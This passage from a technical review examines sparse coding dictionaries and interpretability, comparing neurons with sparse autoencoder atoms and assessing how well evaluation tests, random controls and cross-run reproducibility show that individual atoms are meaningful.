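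Producing signals that fit the model also takes care. If one starts from a sparse deepest code and arbitrary dictionaries, the codes closer to the signal fill up with non-zero weights. Papyan, Romano and Elad therefore construct one-dimensional signals with a single filter per layer for their experiments. The first filter is a wavelet of length 29 that moves in steps of six, which gives a coherence of 0.00024. Dictionaries trained on photographs can be very far from this, as the scattering network's sμ of 60 illustrates.

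### Sparse coding layers in recognition networks

In some networks, each layer solves a sparse coding problem instead of making a single comparison. *Supervised Deep Sparse Coding Networks* (Sun, Nasrabadi and Tran, 2017) stacks 14 such layers under a linear classifier. Each layer computes a non-negative code with FISTA, an accelerated sparse coding algorithm, and passes it to the next layer. The classification loss trains all the dictionaries and sparsity penalties together. The network's error was 5.81% on CIFAR-10 and 19.93% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 error was lower than that of a conventional residual network with 1,001 layers.

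Sun and colleagues alternate wide dictionaries with narrow ones in this network because a wide dictionary can give similar inputs very different codes. The narrow layers are meant to bring these codes back together. Sun and colleagues describe the atoms of the narrow layers as cluster centres and the codes as degrees of membership.

This description is based on a mathematical relation between non-negative sparse coding and K-means, a method that assigns each input to the nearest of several centres. But a sparse code can activate several atoms at once, in which case an individual atom may not resemble any input. For example, if every patch is the sum of a stroke and a background texture, a dictionary of strokes and textures can reproduce all the patches without containing the average of any group of them. The training also dropped the constraint that atoms have unit length, because enforcing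 it kept the network from converging. Weights on different atoms are therefore directly comparable only after correcting for the atoms' lengths.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, criticise this earlier network as very slow to train and without demonstrated benefits for interpretability or robustness. They replace only the first convolution of a standard ResNet with a sparse coding layer, whose dictionary contains unit-length atoms at every position of the image. They train this dictionary along with the rest of the network, using the classification loss. On ImageNet, their 18-layer version processes 1,800 images per second during training, compared with 51 for the network of Sun and colleagues.

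The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on copies with added Gaussian noise, averaged over several noise levels.

| Network | Iterations | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | | 68.98 | 22.73 |
| Sparse first layer, λ as in training | 2 | 69.47 | 24.98 |
| Sparse first layer, λ adapted to the noise | 2 | 69.47 | 29.16 |
| Sparse first layer, λ adapted to the noise | 8 | 69.79 | 30.91 |

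The sparse layer does not reduce accuracy on clean images, and a version that replaces every convolution also reaches 69.37%. With 34 layers, the sparse version and the ordinary ResNet are almost equal, at 72.67% and 72.83%.

Most of the gain on noisy images comes from raising λ after training, which removes more of the noise. To choose λ, Dai and colleagues add noise of the same type to training images, find the best λ at each noise level, and relate it to the size of the residual. The method therefore requires the type of noise to be specified in advance, and ResNet-18 was not given this information. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 images, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.94 increased accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%.

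On CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors, accuracy rose from 0.11% to 35.18% after λ was tuned, but the alterations were computed against the network with λ = 0.1. An attacker who knew the new λ could recompute them, so the 35.18% is weak evidence of how well the tuned network would resist such an attacker.

Two iterations are also too few, in general, to produce a sparse code. In the example with two overlapping atoms, FISTA with a step size of 0.5 reaches about (0.54, 0.35) after two iterations, still far from the exact code. FISTA's acceleration has no effect until the third iteration. Using eight iterations instead of two improved accuracy on clean ImageNet images by only 0.3 points, which suggests that the later layers do not need precise codes.

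These comparisons show that a sparse layer can replace an ordinary one, but provide little evidence about its individual atoms. In the main networks, the sparse layer is the first of 18 or 34, so its atoms are small patterns of pixels, and all the other layers come between them and the classes. Such an atom could be a good building block of images without favouring any class. Dai and colleagues developed a way to visualise the version with sparse coding in every layer. They regard this as preliminary evidence of interpretability and leave further study to future work.

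White-box transformers, which began with a design called CRATE in 2023, bring a similar idea to transformers, the networks behind current language models. An ordinary transformer alternates attention, which moves information between words or image patches, with MLP blocks, which process each position separately. CRATE replaces the MLP block with one step of sparse coding. The block's input β is both the vector to approximate and the first guess at the code:

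α = max(β + ηDᵀ(β − Dβ) − ηλ, 0).

If D is square, its atoms are orthogonal and the step size η is 1, this simplifies to max(Dᵀβ − λ, 0), which is the exact non-negative code. If the atoms overlap, one step generally doesn't reach the exact code, so a layer's output can contain zeros without being the sparse code of its input.

### Neurons as atoms

Ordinary MLP blocks have the form of a dictionary. Each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that transformer layers read from and add to. We can regard the output vectors as atoms, the activations as their coefficients and the neurons' input weights as detector directions. But MLP blocks are not trained to reconstruct their input, and in current models the activations can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, so whether they behave like a sparse code is an empirical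 question.

For years, most researchers doubted that individual neurons could be read as interpretable features, because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads them over shared neurons. Superposition was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

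In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Much of it came from the image classifier InceptionV1, which Cammarata retrained with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved versions. According to Cammarata, a smaller network has coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds, rather than neurons that mix unrelated things.

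Each neuron in a language model has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many functions that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

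That example also shows why the 90% figure is hard to interpret. Someone who watched the neuron develop would count one function where someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes, and advises against treating it as precise.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the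 neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A description such as "boats" can pass this test without capturing what distinguishes the neuron from others that respond to ships. In a harder test, replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

How sparse the activations are depends on whether we measure the share of neurons that are active or their number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A description of one token that lists 286,000 active atoms is too long to read, even if every atom has a clear meaning. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons'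 apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. No one has run the same test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

Such codes may still be no denser than the alternatives in absolute terms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

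### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

An atom and its detector can differ, and neurons have separate weights for the two. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix software with scripture, but its output has the single function of adding "John".

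Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not be counted. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an atom of this kind can be read without first working out what it means in each layer.

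The neuron in the "John" example comes close to a class-discriminative atom if we treat the possible next words as classes, because it raises the score of one class whatever activated it. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent related concepts, so the fact is spread over many readable atoms.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model by adding neurons' output vectors to its activations worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, because a neuron's output vector can be a good pattern for a concept even if the neuron's activity is only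 a moderately good filter for it.

### The case against neurons as atoms

Some researchers question whether neurons are the right units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, which depend on the context. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons into finer directions using only the model's weights. They rotate a neuron's weight vector until it favours a few words very strongly over the rest of the vocabulary, and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. If one neuron yields several meaningful channels, then the neuron is a composite of smaller atoms.

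Comparing models gives another reason for caution, because larger models have a smaller share of neurons in common. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched independently trained models for pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match in activity. These shared neurons matter for identifiability because a neuron that recurs in separate models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 to 25 times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall to between a tenth and a quarter of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

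The shared neurons also become more selective as models grow, while the other neurons, which make up a growing majority, remain less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which important features have dedicated neurons and the remaining features are combined in the same neurons. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, although the two studies measure different things. A neuron can have a describable function and still be less selective than the shared neurons, and not every readable neuron need have a close match.

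Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions, but that the MLP neurons do not. This would be consistent with both kinds of evidence. Each neuron could then be readable on its own even though the neurons' output vectors overlap, as long as one reads its activation directly instead of projecting the residual stream onto its output vector.

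## What tests of dictionaries learned without labels show about single atoms

Researchers have tested the atoms of sparse autoencoders far more thoroughly than those of any dictionary trained on a classification loss. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, usually without class labels, so some of the results may not hold for atoms learned with labels.

A test based only on when an atom is active cannot detect that the atom points in the wrong direction, whichever loss was used to learn it. Under either loss, many different dictionaries can also do almost equally well, so two training runs can end with different atoms.

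These numbers may not carry over to dictionaries trained with a classification loss. A reconstruction loss favours atoms that are active often and strongly, and therefore common patterns, whereas a classification loss can favour a rare pattern that identifies the class over a common one that doesn't. Removing an atom may also have a larger effect in the sparse scattering network, because its classifier receives only the code.

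*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that falls between training with labels and training without them. It changes the reconstruction loss so that predictors refitted to the reconstruction do about as well as predictors fitted to the original activations. According to the paper, preserving this predictive performance does not imply that labelled concepts become concentrated in a few atoms.

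### Atoms rated against neurons

The best-known favourable evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, May 2024), which compared 100 randomly chosen atoms, from a dictionary of about a million, with 100 randomly chosen neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each atom or neuron, then used that explanation to predict activations it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the atoms.

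Claude 3 Opus also graded how well a description fits the text that activates an atom, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Randomly chosen atoms again scored higher than neurons. For 82% of the atoms checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the atom, so most were not copies of neurons.

In a study of four atoms chosen for their simple interpretations, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, strong activations almost always fitted the atom's description, but weak ones often did not. The bridge atom, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to measure whether an atom responds every time its concept appears, and the study left that question largely open.

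They also tested whether atoms influence the model. When they held the bridge atom at ten times its maximum activity, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that that atom's direction affects behaviour, but it covers only one atom, which they had picked for its clarity.

The ratings show that atoms were easier to describe than neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They don't show how much of this advantage came from learning the right directions, because the study didn't compare the learned atoms with a dictionary of random ones. They also can't show that a readable atom matches a feature of the network, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

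### Recovering features that the experimenter chose

Real data comes with no list of true features to compare atoms against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made data from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each data vector as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs, each with the correct number of atoms and the correct average number of active atoms. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with its most similar atom.

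When all features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of atoms active for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Real features are unlikely to be equally common. In another version of the data, the most common feature was active in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about three in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect that TopK had recovered about five times as many true features as the others.

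A dictionary can reconstruct the data well without recovering most of the features, because the most common 7–9% of them supply between 50% and 59% of all activations. It can explain much of the variance with these features alone and cover part of the rest with atoms that match no particular feature.

The equal-frequency result also shows that large coherence does not rule out correct atoms. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the two most similar have an inner product μ of about 0.5. With s = 20 active features, sμ is about 10, which is 20 times the limit of 1/2 in the theorems on sparse codes. TopK still found nearly every feature.

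Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent, which real features are not. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK's atoms again matched the true features best. With 20 active atoms, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest atom was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, while the explained variance ranged from 77% to 90%.

A classification loss might recover rare features better than a reconstruction loss. If a feature appears in one image out of 10,000 but always in the same class, an atom for it barely improves reconstruction but could help classify the images that contain it. This is a conjecture, because nobody has run the synthetic test with labels.

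### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built the random comparison that earlier studies lacked. They trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, and prevented parts of some of them from learning:

- a frozen decoder has random atoms and learned detectors;
- a frozen encoder has random detectors and learned atoms;
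- a soft-frozen decoder has atoms that can move, but only while their cosine with their random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

They then applied three common tests of atoms. In the interpretability test, one language model describes an atom from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the atom. Sparse probing picks the atom whose activity differs most between texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests whether that atom alone can detect the concept. Causal editing transfers some of the weights in the code for "Tokyo" to the code for "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

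The dictionaries with frozen parts scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures come from different frozen variants, and no single variant did well on every measure. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active atoms, using the better-performing kind of random start for each variant.

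| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 atom | Probing, 5 atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The random atoms of the frozen decoder are much worse for causal editing, the test that uses the atoms' directions. The soft-frozen atoms match the trained ones on this test, but they are less random than they may seem. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a learned one. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

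Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen atom has practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, and conclude that the tests do not require meaningful directions. The calculation is correct, but it does not rule out partial alignment with a feature. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which restricts the learned part to at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. So even a small learned part may be enough for editing, or the test may depend little on the atoms' directions.

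In some settings, the editing test hardly distinguishes trained dictionaries from frozen ones. Its score averages whether the chosen attribute changes and whether the others stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained dictionaries scored 0.51 to 0.53 and frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. One frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing still scored 0.485.

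Across all settings, with three training runs per variant, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

### What the tests measure

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) helps explain these results. It shuffled the atoms of a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B among the detectors, so that each detector kept its activity but was paired with the wrong atom. Scores for automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing hardly changed, while scores on three other tests, including causal editing, fell sharply.

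Interpretability and probing scores therefore measure the detectors. A frozen decoder still has learned detectors, so its good scores don't show whether random atoms are as good as learned ones. The frozen encoder is the better control because its detectors are random. Only about 30% of its atoms had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained average was 0.90. Even so, 30% is surprisingly many for random detectors.

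Another weakness of sparse probing is that it reports on the best atom for a concept out of tens of thousands, some of which will correlate with the concept by chance. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* replaced the encoder with a random one of the same sparsity, scores dropped clearly on all six of its tests, but the probing score was still 0.744. Someone who saw only that number might mistake the random encoder for a weak but working dictionary.

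So training does improve on randomness, but high scores on these tests still do not show that individual atoms are correct. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They also argue that TopK's success on synthetic data does not extend to language models, because its frozen variants are competitive there too. This inference is doubtful because it relies on tests they have just shown to be poor at telling good atoms from bad ones.

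### Atoms that recur between training runs

If atoms correspond to real features, independent training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once by comparing the atoms and once by comparing their detectors. An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

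By this definition, two runs on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 atoms, and two runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced it. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the weights were more consistent between runs than TopK, although TopK had recovered the most features from synthetic data, so a more consistent method does not necessarily recover more of the true features.

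Atoms found in only one run could still be readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the closest atom in the other run was unrelated. Atoms found in both runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that another run would find the same atom.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms per dictionary. The average atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most atoms recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the lower figures, because they compared only the atoms, not the detectors.

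The stable atoms contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable atoms' lower activity, but this still degraded both much less than removing the stable atoms did. Unstable atoms more often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

As a group, however, the unstable atoms were reproducible, because they covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run. For example, one run might find the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might find (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets are orthogonal and span the same space, but no atom in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any atom in the other, so none would count as recurring under a cosine threshold of 0.7.

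Conversely, atoms with similar directions can be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study on image data, includes a control that shuffles the detectors but leaves the atoms unchanged. Each atom then has a match in the shuffled copy with a cosine of 1, but the two are active on different inputs. The study's rule for predicting whether two matched atoms will pass its test therefore compares their detectors as well as their directions. It requires a cosine of 0.96 between the atoms, which is much stricter than 0.7, a threshold that allows an angle of 45 degrees.

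### Are atoms basic units?

An atom could recur in every run and still be a mixture of simpler features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 by inserting atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and recording the reconstruction error. Some atoms lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, a dictionary with 1,536 atoms had an atom for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary with 768 atoms had nothing similar. Other atoms raised the error because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already represented.

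Some of the duplicates resembled several atoms of the smaller dictionary at once. A sparsity penalty can lead a dictionary to learn one atom for "blue square" instead of separate atoms for "blue" and "square", as in the example of stripes and grass. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of the first. It described each atom as a sum of about four of 2,304 "meta-atoms". An atom for Albert Einstein combined meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others.

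These sums explained 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the listed parts do not fully account for them. A similar fit to random directions would explain only about a tenth, on a rough estimate, so the atoms do share parts. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units and that researchers should choose the size to suit their task. This matters less for class features, because an atom for Siamese cats can be a good class feature even though "Siamese cat" is a combination of fur, colour and shape. But dictionary size partly determines whether the atoms look like classes or like their parts.

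### Coherence and readability in vision models

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues measured how coherence relates to the readability of atoms. They trained three designs of sparse autoencoder on three vision models and three image collections, for a total of 27 combinations.

The readability test divided images into a 4 × 4 grid, and one model captioned each cell. A language model was given the captions and the atom's activity for five images and named the common concept. It then predicted the atom's activity for ten more images. The readability score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, as expected.

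They also ran a small check of the score against people. Sixteen participants did the same task for two atoms, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the participants' scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This gives the score some support as a substitute for human judgement, but hardly enough to rank dictionaries with confidence.

The standard measures mostly did not correlate with one another, and none correlated strongly with the readability score. The averages of the published results for each design show that coherence is not very informative. Matching pursuit (MP) selects atoms one at a time and compares each with what the earlier ones left unexplained.

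| Design | Share of atoms active | Coherence | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| MP | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 |

TopK and MP have almost the same coherence, but MP's readability score is more than four times as high. Across all 27 combinations, the correlation between coherence and readability is only about −0.16. It is −0.55 within MP and −0.04 within TopK, but with nine combinations each, both values are compatible with no relationship.

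One reason is that coherence depends on a single pair of atoms. A dictionary of thousands of atoms has a coherence of 1 if it contains one duplicate, however distinct the others are. The average overlap between atoms that are active on the same inputs might be a better guide. It may also matter that MP, like the sparse scattering network, corrects for overlap between atoms.

Sparsity and coherence correlated strongly, but in the opposite direction to the one expected from theory, with sparser dictionaries having more similar atoms. This comes largely from the design with the sparsity penalty, which had low coherence but codes that were not sparse at all. Its coherence was also identical to four decimal places for all three image collections. This would be unlikely if training had reshaped the atoms, and it suggests that the most similar pair never moved from its random starting position.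 Low coherence alone is not a sign of success, because random directions in a large space have it without representing anything.

### Comparing atoms with annotated concepts

Human annotations offer a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with objects. For each concept, they looked for the atom that is active on images with the concept and inactive on the rest. They also looked for groups of up to three atoms, counting a group as active if any member was.

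In every design, groups matched the concepts better than single atoms did. Both did much worse than linear classifiers trained to detect each concept, so the activations contained information that no atom or small group isolated. The grouping method may explain part of this gap. It works if one atom covers striped bellies on sparrows and another covers them on wrens, but not if one atom responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a striped belly then requires both to be active.

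An atom could also match a concept's labels by responding to something that merely accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one object from a scene, and checked whether the matched atoms responded in the right direction. For TopK on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but beyond a fairly small size their matched atoms responded much worse to the edits. A larger dictionary has more atoms to choose from, so one is more likely to fit the labels by accident.

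The study included controls that many others omit. With untrained autoencoders or random activity, the matching scores fell clearly and the response to edits dropped to almost zero. A popular measure of whether an atom responds to similar images barely changed, so it is useless for telling learned atoms from random ones.

A description of an atom can mistake something that appears alongside its feature for the feature itself. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, added an atom to the representation of a blank white image and asked a vision-language model what it saw. Random directions gave much worse descriptions. The usual method is to describe the images that activate an atom most. The researchers examined 300 atoms for which the new method's descriptions fitted the active image regions much better than the usual method's.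 In 125 cases, the usual method named an animal where the new one named a background, such as branches behind a bird. Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced these cases to 23.

The same mistake would be easy to make with class-trained atoms. If an atom for branches is most active on photographs of one bird species, its top images all belong to that class, and a reader would probably name it after the bird. The atom might still help predict the class, but it would do so by detecting branches.

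### Controls for atoms trained on labels

Random atoms, repeated training runs and known features could all serve as controls for the sparse scattering network. Each would need some adjustment, because the linear map L in front of the dictionary is also trained.

For the random control, one could freeze the 2,048 atoms at random directions and train the rest. But L has seven times as many parameters as the dictionary, so training it could transform the data to fit the random atoms. It is safer to fix L as well, using principal component analysis, which lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. One would then compare the class selectivity of frozen and trained atoms, and the accuracy lost on the most affected class when each atom is removed. The frozen atoms will not score zero, because the classifier adapts to whatever code it receives and every atom responds more to some of the 1,000 classes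 than to others. Only the difference between the two groups can count as evidence that training made the atoms discriminative. Adding a dictionary trained for reconstruction to the comparison would show how much of that difference is due to the labels.

Comparing training runs also requires a fixed L. If L rotates the representation and all the atoms rotate with it, the codes and predictions stay the same, but the atoms of two runs no longer line up. A cosine threshold of 0.7 for matching atoms would be too low, since two atoms in the network's own dictionary may have an inner product of 0.73. Matched atoms should agree in direction, in their activity on new images, and in the classes they favour.

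One could replace the scattering data with synthetic data whose features are known, where each sample is a sum of about 82 of 2,048 chosen directions in 256 dimensions. Some features would belong to one class, some to several and some to none, and each kind would include both common and rare features. After training the dictionary on the labels alone, one can count how many class features have a matching atom and how many atoms mix several features. If the dictionary recovers rare class features that a dictionary trained for reconstruction misses, then the results from sparse autoencoders are too pessimistic for atoms trained on labels. If it classifies well with mixed atoms, then a dictionary trained on labels can also perform well without having readable atoms.
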